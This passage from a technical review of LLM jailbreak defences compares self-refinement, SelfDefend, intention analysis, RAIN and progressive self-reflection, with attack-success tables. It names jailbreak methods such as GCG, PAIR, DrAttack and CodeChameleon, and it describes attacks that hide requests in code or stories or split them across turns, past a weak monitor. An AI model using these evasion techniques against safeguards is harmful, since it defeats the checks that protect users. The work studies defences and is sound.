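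Other researchers had trained the scoring model, which Kim and colleagues call the cost model, to rate harm. The generator criticizes and rewrites its own answers, but the decision to intervene is not a self-check because it depends on the cost model's score. Models with little safety training sometimes found nothing wrong with a harmful answer, so Kim and colleagues made every criticism begin with the words "The problem with this response is that". A generator that has to start this way will criticize harmless answers too, so the loop needs an outside judge in this form.

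Most failures happened in step 4. The generator often wrote a correct criticism and then produced another harmful answer, because the rewrite prompt still contained the jailbreak and the generator followed it again. To prevent this, the researchers wrapped the request and the answer in JSON or presented them as values in a few lines of Python code. The generator is then more likely to treat the jailbreak as text to work on than as an instruction. Attackers use the same formats to distract a model from the harm in a request.

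The test used 619 jailbreak prompts, which produced 2,623 answers from each model. Without a defence, attacks succeeded 79.7% of the time on Zephyr 7B and 74.1% on Starling 7B, two open models with little safety training. Self-refinement reduced this sharply:

| Model | Format | After 1 round | After 4 rounds | After 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | plain text | 5.3% | 1.9% | 1.4% |
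| Zephyr 7B | code | 1.9% | 0.4% | 0.3% |
| Zephyr 7B | JSON | 1.8% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Starling 7B | plain text | 2.0% | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| Starling 7B | code | 0.6% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Starling 7B | JSON | 0.5% | 0.2% | 0.2% |

One round with JSON lowered the rate as much as four rounds in plain text. On Llama 2 7B, which has had safety training, the rate fell from 11.9% to zero after one round in any format.

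These rates are seriously flawed because the cost model that decides when to stop rewriting also decides whether the attack succeeded. If it wrongly passes a harmful answer, the loop releases the answer and the experiment counts it as safe. More rounds can only make this worse, since they give the generator more chances to write a harmful answer that the cost model passes. The cost model was right about 95.6% of the time on a standard test set, and an error rate of about one in 23 is too high to establish an attack success rate of one in a thousand. The comparison between formats after one round is more believable, because the same cost model scored all of them and there is no obvious reason why JSON would help the generator get harmful answers past it.

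Under the rewrite rules, the generator must begin with a refusal, explain the risks and offer a harmless alternative. Kim and colleagues used another trained model to score how helpful safe answers were. Starling's average was 4.47 without a defence, 4.18 after one round of plain self-refinement and 3.89 with JSON. Zephyr's rose from 5.01 to 5.44 with plain text and to 5.09 with JSON. A defence that only adds safety reminders to the prompt scored much lower, at 2.43 and 2.23. However, the undefended averages cover answers that were safe from the start, while the others cover answers that the generator had to repair, so Zephyr's apparent gain may have nothing to do with the rewriting.

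GPT-4 also compared Starling's rewrites with safe answers from Llama 2 and judged Starling's at least as good in nearly 78% of cases. The researchers tried the same comparison with three human raters but set the results aside because the raters agreed with one another only slightly more often than expected by chance. The raters agreed with GPT-4 even less.

All of these answers were responses to jailbreak prompts, so it is unknown how often the loop would rewrite a good answer to an ordinary question. This depends mainly on the cost model's false positive rate.

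### What the user receives, and what it costs

| Defence | Answer passes | Answer fails | Extra work |
|---|---|---|---|
| PARDEN | original answer | the model's own refusal to repeat it | one call of about 60 tokens |
| Backtranslation | original answer | stock refusal | two calls, of which the second can stop after 20 tokens |
| Self-refinement | original answer | a rewrite that refuses, explains and offers an alternative | one scoring of every answer, then two calls per round |

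Backtranslation needs no extra calls if the first answer is already a refusal. Self-refinement takes the least compute of the three for most ordinary traffic, if the developer can run the cost model, because it calls the generator again only when an answer fails. Ten rounds would take twenty calls, but few attacks need that many. The rates for Zephyr with plain text imply an average of about two extra calls per attack.

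Self-refinement also does the least harm after a false alarm. If the checker flags a teacher's translation of a hateful pamphlet, PARDEN and backtranslation withhold the whole text, while a rewrite might at least summarise the pamphlet's argument. But the user may not realise how much of the text has changed. The software also releases the rewrite from the last permitted round without scoring it, even if it is still harmful.

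The wording of a refusal can also give an attacker useful information. Wang and colleagues chose a fixed refusal so that blocked requests would reveal as little as possible about the defence. PARDEN's refusals are in the model's own words and often explain what the model objected to, which could help an attacker revise the request and try again.

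## Checking the request instead of the answer

The defences in the last two sections run after the generator has finished its answer. A check on the request can begin as soon as the request arrives, but it can use only the user's wording.

### Two copies at once (SelfDefend)

In *SelfDefend*, the software sends each request to two copies of a model at the same time. One copy, the generator, answers as usual, but the software holds back its answer. The other, the checker, receives the request inside a detection prompt, in a fresh context. If the checker replies "No", the software releases what the generator has written so far and lets the rest follow. If the checker finds something harmful, the user gets a refusal that quotes the harmful part.

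There are two detection prompts. The direct prompt tells the checker to copy out any part of the request that might violate its safety policies or show an intention to jailbreak it. The intent prompt tells the checker to summarise in one sentence what the user really wants, then judge the summary and copy out any part of it that breaks the rules. The intent prompt also includes two worked examples, one about getting into someone's private data and one about cooking. For a harmless request, the checker outputs only "No" with the direct prompt, but the intent prompt always requires a summary first.

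If the generator needs g seconds and the checker c seconds, the full response takes about as long as the slower of the two:

extra delay ≈ max(0, c − g)

If writing a recipe takes six seconds and checking the request takes one, running both at once adds no delay. But if the generator refuses a request in half a second, the user waits another half second for the check to finish. In tests with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, over 95% of ordinary requests had no extra delay in three of the four combinations of model and prompt. The exception was GPT-3.5 with the intent prompt, at about 80%. On jailbreak prompts, the average extra delay was 0.06 seconds for GPT-3.5 and 0.35 seconds for GPT-4. The delay was probably longer for GPT-4 because it refused more of these prompts and its refusals were short.

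These figures compare when complete answers are ready. A user who watches the answer appear word by word still waits c seconds for the first word. Running the copies in parallel also saves less computation than checking the request first could, because the generator starts work on every request.

### Results when a model checks its own requests

In this version, which needs no fine-tuning, GPT-3.5 checked requests to GPT-3.5, and GPT-4 checked requests to GPT-4. The attacks were static. Every row of the table except the last gives attack success rates. The rows for optimised and model-written attacks each show the average over three attacks.

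| Requests | GPT-3.5 alone | with direct prompt | with intent prompt | GPT-4 alone | with direct prompt | with intent prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written jailbreaks (DAN) | 25.6% | 24.2% | 0.7% | 4.7% | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| Optimised (GCG, AutoDAN, RLbreaker) | 70.3% | 64.0% | 24.7% | 18.7% | 0.3% | 4.0% |
| Model-written (PAIR, TAP, LLM-Fuzzer) | 67.7% | 57.0% | 16.0% | 27.7% | 6.0% | 13.0% |
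| Indirect (DrAttack) | 78.0% | 78.0% | 71.0% | 74.0% | 4.0% | 13.0% |
| Indirect (Puzzler) | 98.0% | 96.0% | 22.0% | 90.0% | 26.0% | 28.0% |
| Harmful requests in Bengali | 39.3% | 36.8% | 20.3% | 7.6% | 1.2% | 1.9% |
| Ordinary requests answered | 97.7% | 95.7% | 97.2% | 97.3% | 94.6% | 97.0% |

The direct prompt was the better choice for GPT-4 but nearly useless for GPT-3.5, which replied "No" to between 72% and 100% of the jailbreak prompts, depending on the attack. Summarising the request first helped GPT-3.5 a great deal, except against DrAttack, an indirect attack that conceals what the user wants, which still succeeded 71% of the time. GPT-4 caught most DrAttack prompts with either detection prompt, so how much a checker can infer from a disguised request appears to depend on the model.

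A checker's overall miss rate can understate how often it misses the prompts that the generator would answer. GPT-4 missed 11 of 100 PAIR prompts when checking them with the direct prompt, and complied with 33 of the 100 when generating answers. If the two kinds of failure were independent, about 4 prompts would have got past both copies. Instead, 10 did, so the checker missed 30% of the prompts that the generator complied with. Shared weights could explain this, but some of the 10 may not have been very harmful. In one PAIR example, the original goal was a blog post urging gambling addicts to take payday loans, and the attack had softened it into a neutral discussion of the pros and cons. Any answer without refusal words counted as a successful attack, except for the Bengali requests, where GPT-4 judged the answers.

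The ordinary requests were 805 everyday questions and programming tasks. The direct prompt reduced the share answered by between two and three percentage points, and the intent prompt by less than one. Few of these requests sound alarming, so the figures are a poor guide to how the check would treat a novelist's question about poisons.

### A checker trained for the job

*SelfDefend* also has a version with a fine-tuned checker. Its developers ran GPT-4 with both detection prompts on 38,961 opening messages from conversations in which people tested an AI assistant's safety. They then fine-tuned Llama 2 7B to reproduce GPT-4's outputs, producing one checker for each prompt. The generator stays frozen, but the checker has different weights, so this version is no longer a self-check.

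The table gives attack success rates averaged over the ten attacks, with the direct prompt first and the intent prompt second.

| Generator | No defence | Prompted copy of the generator | Tuned Llama 2 checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 66% | 60% / 24% | 15% / 13% |
| GPT-4 | 32% | 5% / 9% | 11% / 9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 12% | not tested | 6% / 5% |
| Llama 2 7B | 58% | not tested | 12% / 12% |
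| Llama 2 13B | 54% | not tested | 13% / 12% |
| Mistral 7B | 70% | not tested | 12% / 11% |

Tuning helped GPT-3.5, whose own checks were weak, but GPT-4 did best when an untuned copy of itself checked requests using the direct prompt. The results also show that a tuned checker can protect Claude, Llama 2 and Mistral, but the experiment did not test whether any of these models could screen requests for itself.

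The tuned checkers were fast, adding an average of 0.03 seconds with the direct prompt and 0.08 with the intent prompt. However, they were trained only on English text. The direct version let through over 70% of the harmful Bengali requests, compared with 14% for the prompted GPT-4 checker. Only 6% of these attacks succeeded against GPT-4 with the tuned checker in place, mainly because GPT-4 alone resisted all but 7.6%.

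### Reminders and stated intentions

Two simpler methods use a single conversation and no separate checker. One is the self-reminder, which Xie and colleagues proposed in 2023 to protect ChatGPT. The software surrounds the user's request with an instruction to answer responsibly, and the generator replies as usual. This takes one call but produces no verdict for the software to act on.

In intention analysis, the model states what a request is for before it answers. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Intention Analysis Makes LLMs A Good Jailbreak Defender*, divide this into two calls. In the first, the model receives the request x with an instruction a to identify its essential intention, with attention to safety, ethics and law, and not to answer yet. In the second, an instruction b tells the model to answer within its safety rules:

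r₁ = M(a, x)

r₂ = M(a, x, r₁, b)

Here M is the model, r₁ is the stated intention and r₂ is the answer the user receives. Any jailbreak is in x, so the model reads it in both calls.

The 2024 experiment compared these methods with a yes-or-no check, which applied the question from LLM Self Defense to the request. Each figure is an average over four or five attacks.

| Model | No defence | Yes-or-no check on the request | Self-reminder | Intention analysis |
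|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGLM 6B | 72.5% | 34.0% | 21.9% | 2.9% |
| Llama 2 7B | 23.5% | 10.1% | 1.0% | <0.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 13.8% | 3.6% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Vicuna 7B | 79.0% | 48.6% | 48.0% | 2.9% |
| Vicuna 13B | 82.1% | 42.8% | 49.8% | 1.1% |
| MPT 30B | 70.0% | 17.8% | 51.3% | 8.3% |
| DeepSeek 67B | 60.0% | 10.1% | 5.4% | 3.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | 4.0% | 1.6% | 0.8% | 0.2% |

(The published averages for the yes-or-no check on MPT and DeepSeek are lower, apparently because of a division by five instead of four.)

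A reminder was enough for Llama 2 and Llama 3, which were already hard to jailbreak. On the two Vicuna models, about half of the attacks still succeeded despite the reminder. Intention analysis worked on every model, but stating the right intention seems to account for only part of its effect. When the researchers replaced the stated intentions with a meaningless placeholder or random tokens, attack success on one set of jailbreaks stayed below 10%. Much of the effect may come from the second instruction or from the interruption itself. A useful control would be a second turn with the safety instruction but no analysis.

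Recognising a harmful intention also did not guarantee a refusal. MPT 30B identified nearly all the intentions behind the jailbreaks in two of the datasets but still gave harmful answers to as many as 19.3% of those jailbreaks. The model has to act on its own conclusion here, whereas in SelfDefend ordinary software blocks a request once the checker names the harm.

Intention analysis changes every answer, including answers to harmless requests. On AlpacaEval, which compares answers with those of a reference model, it lowered Llama 3's win rate from 78.8% to 69.6% and DeepSeek's from 86.4% to 78.6%. Other models changed little, and Vicuna 13B improved slightly. Despite the two drops, Zhang and colleagues conclude that the method does not significantly reduce helpfulness. The extra call adds about seven seconds per request on Vicuna 7B. A version that combines both steps in one call avoids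 this delay, and it did nearly as well on Vicuna 13B. On ChatGLM, however, it cut attack success only from 45.8% to 39.0%, while two calls cut it to 6.1%.

Reported success rates also depend on how researchers count successful attacks. Human-written DAN jailbreaks succeeded against undefended Llama 2 7B 68% of the time in *SelfDefend*, which searched the answers for refusal words, and 1% of the time in the intention analysis paper, which used GPT-3.5 to judge them. The samples and settings also differed, but the counting method probably accounts for much of the gap.

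More recent results for intention analysis are weaker. In *Reactivating Alignment*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested it against six attacks as a comparison for their own defence. With two calls, attacks succeeded between 1% and 10% of the time on Llama 3.1 8B and between 2% and 13% on Qwen 2.5 14B. With one call, the highest rates were about 20% and 24%. Chen and colleagues argue that a jailbreak can override safety instructions placed in the same prompt. In one of their examples, the model correctly stated the harmful intention, then wrote the harmful text in the same output, and refused only in the second call. A developer could prevent this leak by hiding the first output from the user. A later section covers a 2026 comparison by Mia and colleagues that includes both methods inside an AI agent.

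### What a request can reveal

Sometimes harm is visible in the request but not in the answer, as with the manipulative product review that PARDEN missed. In other cases, the harm depends on what the generator writes. If a user asks for a scene in which a locksmith trains an apprentice, one answer might be about the apprentice's nerves, while another might contain working instructions for opening a particular lock. An answer check can distinguish the two, but a request check has to allow both or block both because the request is the same.

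A request may also depend on earlier messages. A checker that reads only the latest message cannot judge a request like "Now do the same for the second one." Giving it the whole conversation solves that problem but also gives an attacker more text with which to influence the checker's judgment.

### The August 2026 audit

*Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) audited six defences that work on the user's input. SelfDefend, the self-reminder and intention analysis were not among them. Most of the six alter the request or look for unusual text, and most of their designers had tested them mainly on attacks with a recognisable string of adversarial characters. The audit took 100 fluent jailbreak prompts, whose harm lay in their meaning, from public sources and ran them on Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-R1 32B, Phi-4 14B, Granite 4.1 30B, OLMo 3.1 32B and Qwen 3.6 35B.

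Without a defence, four of the six models resisted every prompt. Attacks succeeded 24% of the time on Phi-4 and 56% on Granite, for an average of 13.3% across all six.

| Defence | What it does | Average attack success | Models where success rose | Largest rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothLLM | changes random characters in copies of the request and takes a vote | 15.2% | 2 | 14 points (Phi-4) |
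| Erase-and-Check | deletes text from the end and filters each shortened version | 13.2% | 3 | 11 points (DeepSeek-R1) |
| Self-Denoised Smoothing | masks random words, has the model fill them in and takes a vote | 10.7% | 1 | 12 points (Phi-4) |
| Semantic Smoothing | rewords copies of the request and takes a vote | 16.0% | 3 | 8 points (Phi-4) |
| Perplexity filter | flags text that a language model finds improbable | 11.5% | 2 | 5 points (Gemma 4) |

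Attack success rose in 11 of the 30 combinations of model and defence. Pratap and colleagues suggest that random character changes disrupt the wording a model has learned to refuse but keep the meaning. Rewording a harmful request also keeps its meaning, and may make the model less likely to refuse it.

But the defences probably did not cause all of these rises. A perplexity filter blocks a request or passes it on unchanged, so it can't make a model more willing to comply. Gemma's rate rose from 0% to 5% with the filter, but random variation in the answers, or mistakes by the model that judged them, could produce a difference of this size. SmoothLLM could more plausibly have caused the rise on Phi-4, because it changes what the generator reads. That rise had a p-value of about 0.03, but chance alone would produce about one result that strong in 30 comparisons.

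The sixth defence was a monitor that reads the conversation after every turn. The researchers tested it on 1,000 four-turn conversations per model, in which the attacker divided a harmful goal among several innocent-looking messages:

| Model | One message, no defence | Four turns, monitor running |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 0% | 75.7% |
| Granite 4.1 30B | 56% | 59.9% |
| Phi-4 14B | 24% | 56.1% |
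| Qwen 3.6 35B | 0% | 34.9% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0% | 21.0% |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 0% | 5.0% |

Four models with identical scores on single messages scored between 5% and 75.7% when the harm emerged only from several messages together. The researchers think this is because the models had learned to refuse harmful requests that arrive in one message. The monitor did not make up for this, raising an alarm in 12% of the conversations where the attack succeeded and 15% of the others. Half of the monitoring runs used keywords and half used a language model, so the pooled figures do not show how well the language model did by itself.

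The audit ends with four steps for developers to take before they deploy a defence:

1. Write down what the defence assumes about attacks, working it out from the design if its creators never stated it.
2. Check by calculation whether any promised guarantee is achievable. For example, even a unanimous vote needs at least six copies to show with 95% confidence that a majority of all possible copies would agree.
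3. Measure whether the defence raises attack success as well as whether it lowers it.
4. Test at least one type of attack that extends over several turns.

For SelfDefend, the assumption in the first step would be that a model can recognise the harm in a request from its wording. Its published tests used single requests, so the fourth step still has to be done. A developer would also need to measure refusals of harmless requests, which the audit's single-message tests left out.

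## Rewinding and regenerating while writing (RAIN)

The defences in the last three sections work on the request or the finished answer, but a model can also check and change its answer while writing it. Ordinary generation never goes back to change a token, so one bad word near the start can make the rest of the answer harmful. *RAIN* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2023) introduces Rewindable Auto-regressive Inference, which lets a frozen model try several continuations, score them for harm, and go back to try others before it commits to the next few words.

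Beyond stopping jailbreaks, the researchers wanted to get acceptable answers from models with no safety training. They started from the hypothesis that a model acquires nearly all its knowledge before safety training, which mainly teaches it which kinds of answers to give. If so, searching through the model's possible answers might find acceptable ones without changing the weights.

### How the search works

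The search runs over a tree. At its root are the user's request and the text committed so far. Each branch is a short sequence of tokens that the model has sampled as a possible continuation, and it can have further branches of its own. For every branch, the software records the probability p that the model gave it, the number of visits n, and the value v, which is the average score of the texts that begin with it. One round goes as follows:

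1. The software picks a branch from the root, then picks among that branch's continuations in the same way, until it reaches a branch that has none.
2. The model scores the text up to that point, with +1 for harmless and −1 for harmful.
3. The software updates v and n for every branch on the path.
4. The model samples a few continuations, and the software attaches them to the end of the path.
5. The software rewinds to the root.

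The search runs for a minimum number of rounds, then stops as soon as the most-visited branch at the root has a high enough value or the search reaches a maximum number of rounds. The software adds that branch to the answer and starts a new search from there. Added text is final, so the user can read it while the software generates the rest.

To score a response, the model reads the conversation and chooses between options A and B, one of which says that the response is harmful and the other that it is harmless. Some models tend to pick the same letter whatever it stands for, so the software asks twice, with the labels swapped the second time, and averages the two scores. A model that picks A both times gets +1 once and −1 once, for an average of zero. This cancels the bias, but a score of zero gives the search no information about the text. The wording of the prompt also suggests that the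 model reads the user's request along with the response, including any jailbreak in the request.

To pick a branch, the software compares its siblings and takes the one with the largest value of

v + c·u, where u = p·√N / (1 + n)

Here N is the total number of visits to all the siblings, including the branch itself. The term u is a bonus for branches that the model considers likely but the search has rarely visited, and c sets the weight of that bonus. Li and colleagues adapted the rule from PUCT, an algorithm that Rosin published in 2011, and used c = 2 in all their experiments. Take two branches with invented numbers, so that N = 4 and √N = 2:

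| Branch | p | v | n | u | v + 2u |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | −0.5 | 3 | 0.6 × 2 / 4 = 0.3 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 × 2 / 2 = 0.2 | 0.9 |

The search explores B, although the model gives A three times the probability. Suppose the next text under B is harmful and scores −1. B's value drops to −0.25 over two visits, and its total drops to about 0.05. A's total rises to about 0.17 because its bonus grows with the number of visits to all the siblings. The search therefore returns to A. Over many rounds, branches with good scores collect the most visits. Committing the most-visited branch is safer than committing the one with the highest value, since that value may come from a single lucky score.

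RAIN has no stock refusal. If every branch looks harmful when the search reaches its limit, the software still commits the most-visited one. As a partial remedy, the software has the model sample an extra branch when all the branches from a given point have low values and resemble one another. But the user gets a refusal only if the model samples the beginning of one.

### Spreading a score to similar branches

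Each score costs computation, so Li and colleagues also apply it to branches that resemble the one the model has just scored. Sentence-BERT, a separate small model, turns each text into a list of numbers, and the software measures how similar two siblings are on a scale with a maximum of 1. If the similarity m is above a threshold, the sibling receives part of a visit:

new v = (v·n + γ·m·s) / (n + γ·m)

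new n = n + γ·m

where s is the score and γ is a discount of at most 1, which the researchers set to 0.2.

The paper illustrates this with "To rob a bank", which scores −1. The branch "For robbing" has no visits yet and a similarity of 0.5 to "To rob". The paper sets γ = 1 and reports that the branch's value changes from 0 to −0.5. But the equation gives a value of (0 × 0 + 0.5 × −1) / (0 + 0.5) = −1 and a visit count of 0.5. The revised preprint still has −0.5, so either the example or the equation is wrong.

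Li and colleagues describe the discount as protection against misleading similarities. Under their equation, however, a branch with no visits takes on its neighbour's full score, however small the discount factor γ is. The discount only makes it easier for the branch's own scores to outweigh the borrowed one later. If "For robbing" then gets a score of +1, its value rises to 0.33 with γ = 1 and to 0.82 with γ = 0.2.

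The search doesn't depend heavily on this update. In a test with adversarial suffixes on the chat version of Llama 2 13B, attacks succeeded 19% of the time against full RAIN and 22% without the similarity update. The rate was 25% without the extra branches as well, and 27% without the exploration bonus.

### Results on sensitive questions

Most of the tests used questions from Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, which can draw harmful answers from a model but are not jailbreaks. GPT-4 judged the answers. For comparison, the researchers had each model write 500 complete answers to every question and pick the best one. The table gives the share of harmless answers.

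| Method | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA-2 7B | LLaMA 30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 64.4% | 81.2% | 82.2% |
| Best of 500, chosen by the model | 64.4% | 81.7% | 88.1% |
| RAIN | 69.3% | 86.6% | 97.0% |

The result for LLaMA 30B is impressive for a model with no safety training. All nine percentages are consistent with a test of 202 questions. If the test was that size, RAIN led LLaMA 30B to give harmless answers to about 30 more questions, which is well beyond chance. On the two 7B models, the gain was only 10 or 11 questions, which could be luck.

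Ten people also rated answers from LLaMA-2 13B without knowing which method had produced them. They rated 89.5% of the ordinary answers and 96.6% of RAIN's as harmless. GPT-4 rated 91.1% and 98.3% as harmless, almost the same difference between the methods. RAIN made smaller models slightly less helpful but didn't change how helpful larger ones were. It had no effect on harmlessness in GPT-Neo models, which had at most 2.7 billion parameters.

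RAIN took 4.36 times as long as ordinary generation on LLaMA 30B, 3.95 times on LLaMA 65B and 3.78 times on LLaMA-2 70B, whereas writing 500 answers takes 500 times as long as writing one. These ratios come from the same sensitive questions, most of which the models answered harmlessly at the first attempt, so the search could often stop early. A jailbreak that kept producing low scores would push the search towards its maximum number of rounds and probably lengthen the delay. The developer also needs the probabilities of sampled text and the ability to restart the model from a half-written answer, which companies that sell access to a chat model may not provide.

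The scoring question alone determines what the search aims for, so a developer can change the aim by rewriting a few words of the question. With a question about sentiment, RAIN raised the share of positive film reviews that LLaMA 7B wrote from 62.1% to 82.1%. When the scoring question was about truth, RAIN raised the share of truthful answers that the chat version of Llama 2 13B gave to a set of misleading questions from 69.2% to 74.1%.

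### Jailbreaks, and how well the models judged

The researchers tested RAIN against jailbreaks by attacking three sizes of Vicuna with GCG, the automated search for adversarial suffixes. In the first test, they optimised a separate suffix for each model and request. In the second, they optimised one suffix on the 7B and 13B models together and used it for every model and request.

| Attack success without RAIN → with RAIN | Vicuna 7B | Vicuna 13B | Vicuna 33B |
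|---|---|---|---|
| Suffix made for each model and request | 86% → 72% | 83% → 38% | 94% → 19% |
| One reused suffix | 80% → 55% | 79% → 32% | 34% → 10% |

The largest model was the easiest to jailbreak with a suffix made for it, but with RAIN it was the hardest. All these attacks were static, because the optimisation ran on the model without RAIN's search. Li and colleagues say in a footnote that they don't claim robustness against adaptive attacks and leave designing them to others. A later section covers attacks on the checker.

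They also measured how often models judged correctly whether answers to the sensitive questions were harmful, again with GPT-4 as the reference:

| Approximate size | LLaMA | LLaMA-2 |
|---|---|---|
| 7B | 52% | 52% |
| 13B | 60% | 61% |
| 30B | 81% | not tested |
| 65B to 70B | 84% | 98% |

RAIN's benefit rises with the checker's accuracy. On Vicuna 7B, RAIN stopped only about one in six of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. Vicuna is built from LLaMA-family models, so its 7B version probably had a checker little better than chance. This evidence is indirect, because the researchers did not measure the accuracy of Vicuna itself, or of any model judging answers to jailbreaks.

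A single accuracy figure is also hard to interpret without knowing the mix of harmful and harmless texts. About 82% of LLaMA 30B's ordinary answers were harmless. On such a mix, a checker that called everything harmless would score 82%, slightly more than LLaMA 30B's 81%. The 7B models' 52% may mean that each mostly picked the same letter regardless of the text, since a model that always picks option A is right exactly half the time once the labels are swapped.

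Size alone doesn't make a model a better checker on every task. In *Tree of Thoughts*, a model explores and scores intermediate steps of a problem, much as RAIN explores pieces of text. *Understanding When Tree of Thoughts Succeeds* (2024) tested three models of different sizes as checkers for a puzzle about combining numbers to make 24, and found almost no difference between them. LLaMA 7B, which could hardly recognise harm, must have recognised a positive film review fairly often for the search to gain twenty points.

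### What a search can gain from a weak checker

A search can in principle accumulate small amounts of evidence from a checker that is right slightly more than half the time, but no amount of searching makes the answers safer if the checker is right exactly half the time. How much evidence the search accumulates depends on the checker's accuracy and on whether its mistakes are independent.

Consider a difficult request, to which the model writes a harmless answer only 5% of the time. Suppose that the checker has the same accuracy a on harmful and harmless text. If it approves an answer k times and its mistakes are independent, the odds that the answer is harmless are

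odds after = odds before × (a / (1 − a))ᵏ

Starting from 5%, the chance that an approved answer is really harmless becomes:

| Accuracy | After one approval | After three approvals |
|---|---|---|
| 52% | 5.4% | 6.3% |
| 61% | 7.6% | 17% |
| 81% | 18% | 80% |
| 98% | 72% | over 99.9% |

This may explain why 500 answers helped so little. A set of 500 answers to the difficult request would contain 25 harmless ones. With an accuracy of 81%, LLaMA 30B would approve about 20 of these, along with about 90 of the 475 harmful ones. An answer chosen at random from those approved would be harmless only 18% of the time, and generating another 500 would not improve the proportion. In this example, the sample already contains harmless answers, but the checker can't reliably tell them from the harmful ones. Li and colleagues instead attribute the small gain to the immense number of possible texts, which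 random sampling can't cover, and that may also be part of the explanation.

RAIN scores the text repeatedly as it grows, so a harmful answer must pass several checks. But the three-approval column is a best case, because the same model judges overlapping versions of the same text. If it misjudges a sentence once, it will probably misjudge it again with five more words attached.

The small gains on the 7B models may not come from the checker. If every branch had the same value, the rule would visit branches roughly in proportion to their probability and commit the most probable one, whereas ordinary sampling sometimes picks improbable words. RAIN would therefore change the text even with a useless checker, and might make it a little safer. Replacing the model's scores with random ones would test this, but the published comparisons don't include such a run.

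Chen, White and colleagues (2024), in *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?*, controlled the checker's accuracy directly, on tasks unrelated to safety. They had the 13B version of CodeLlama, a programming model, write database queries and short programs that solve school maths problems. They simulated a checker by scoring its outputs against the right results and inverting the scores at a set rate. When the checker was right 80% of the time or less, tree search did worse than writing several complete answers and choosing the highest-scoring one. At about 90%, tree search improved sharply and overtook the simpler method, although it took at least 10 to 20 times as long.

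Real checkers were mostly less than 90% accurate. CodeLlama 13B distinguished correct programs from incorrect ones with 49% to 62% accuracy, depending on the dataset. GPT-4 Turbo was 76% accurate on database queries and 94% accurate on maths.

A search guided by LLaMA 30B beat the best of 500 answers by nine percentage points, although by this standard it should not have. The tasks differ in ways that favour RAIN. Few of the queries a model might write are correct, but a great many texts are harmless, including every refusal and every change of subject, so a search for harmless text can make mistakes and still find an acceptable answer. Harm also tends to show early, since the opening words of an answer often reveal whether the model is complying, whereas half a query seldom reveals whether the whole will work. Chen and colleagues report that models struggled to judge partial programs in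 preliminary tests, so their search completed each program before scoring it, which took considerable computation.

### A simpler way to rewind (Progressive Self-Reflection)

According to *TrajGuard* (2026), a paper on detecting jailbreaks during generation, most defences that act at this stage require training an additional safety or reward model. Few use only the frozen model's own judgment, as RAIN does. *Think Twice, Generate Once* (Phan, Li and Lei, 2025) describes one that does, using rewinding without RAIN's tree search.

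Progressive Self-Reflection pauses the generator every 32 tokens. It puts the answer so far into a sentence whose next word should be "harmless" or "harmful", and compares the probabilities the model gives the two words. If "harmless" is at least as probable, the generator continues. Otherwise, the method deletes everything written since the last check that passed, and the generator tries again from there or gives a safe fallback answer.

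A false alarm does much less harm in this scheme than in LLM Self Defense, where it blocks the whole answer. Here the generator usually only has to rewrite the last 32 tokens. But long answers go through many checks. If each check had a 1% false positive rate and the errors were independent, an answer with ten checks would have a 9.6% chance of at least one unnecessary rewind.

The next table gives attack success rates for eight static attacks, first without the defence, then with one check per answer, then with checks until the end of the answer. GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR are the automated attacks from earlier sections. ReNeLLM, CodeChameleon and DeepInception hide the request in another task, a piece of code or a story. ICA and MSJ put examples of compliance in the prompt.

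| Attack | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | 73.9% → 33.8% → 15.8% | 43.5% → 5.5% → 3.4% |
| AutoDAN | 72.9% → 4.0% → 0% | 27.0% → 1.0% → 1.0% |
| PAIR | 28.6% → 26.5% → 18.4% | 36.7% → 25.5% → 20.4% |
| ReNeLLM | 80.5% → 65.8% → 23.9% | 47.2% → 16.2% → 9.9% |
| CodeChameleon | 96.4% → 92.3% → 60.5% | 93.3% → 67.6% → 30.2% |
| DeepInception | 86.6% → 67.6% → 29.1% | 88.7% → 3.4% → 0.6% |
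| ICA | 49.6% → 0% → 0% | 8.7% → 0% → 0% |
| MSJ | 48.6% → 0.3% → 0.3% | 36.2% → 14.4% → 8.4% |

One check is enough when the answer quickly becomes openly harmful. Against the disguised requests, Llama needed checks throughout the answer, and CodeChameleon still succeeded 60.5% of the time. An attack that presents the request as a language game succeeded 84.8% of the time on Qwen, even with full checking. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that the method can catch only what the model itself classifies as harmful.

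They also compared self-reflection with separate guard models, using Qwen2.5 14B as the generator. The most consistent guard was NemoGuard, an 8-billion-parameter model from NVIDIA. With NemoGuard, 1.0% of DeepInception attacks succeeded, compared with 5.3% for self-reflection, but self-reflection did better against CodeChameleon (31.5% compared with 38.5%) and ReNeLLM (13.2% compared with 21.4%). With enough checks per answer, self-reflection therefore roughly matched a dedicated guard model here, without needing memory for a second model.

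The method also worked on a version of Llama 3.1 8B without safety training. Unsafe answers fell from 89.4% to 5.5% on one set of harmful requests, and from 96.2% to 16.2% on AdvBench. These results suggest that a model of this size can judge harm better than chance without safety training, although LLaMA 7B seemed to judge it at random in 2023. Llama 3.1 is a newer model, but the form of the question may matter too, because comparing the probabilities of two ordinary words doesn't require the model to connect a letter with a statement.

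Scores on summarising, mathematics and general knowledge hardly changed. But these tasks rarely sound dangerous, so they are a poor test of whether the method interferes with harmless requests that do, such as a nurse's question about overdoses.

The delay depends on the number of checks. With one check per answer, Llama 3.1 took 4,822 seconds to summarise a set of harmless dialogues, and attacks in a separate test succeeded 10% of the time. Phan and colleagues then trained a small network to predict from the model's activations how many checks a request needs. This cut the time to about 4,000 seconds and attack success to 8%. The language model's weights stay fixed, but the developer has to collect examples and train the network, which the basic method doesn't require.

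### Comparing predictions with and without the request (AED)

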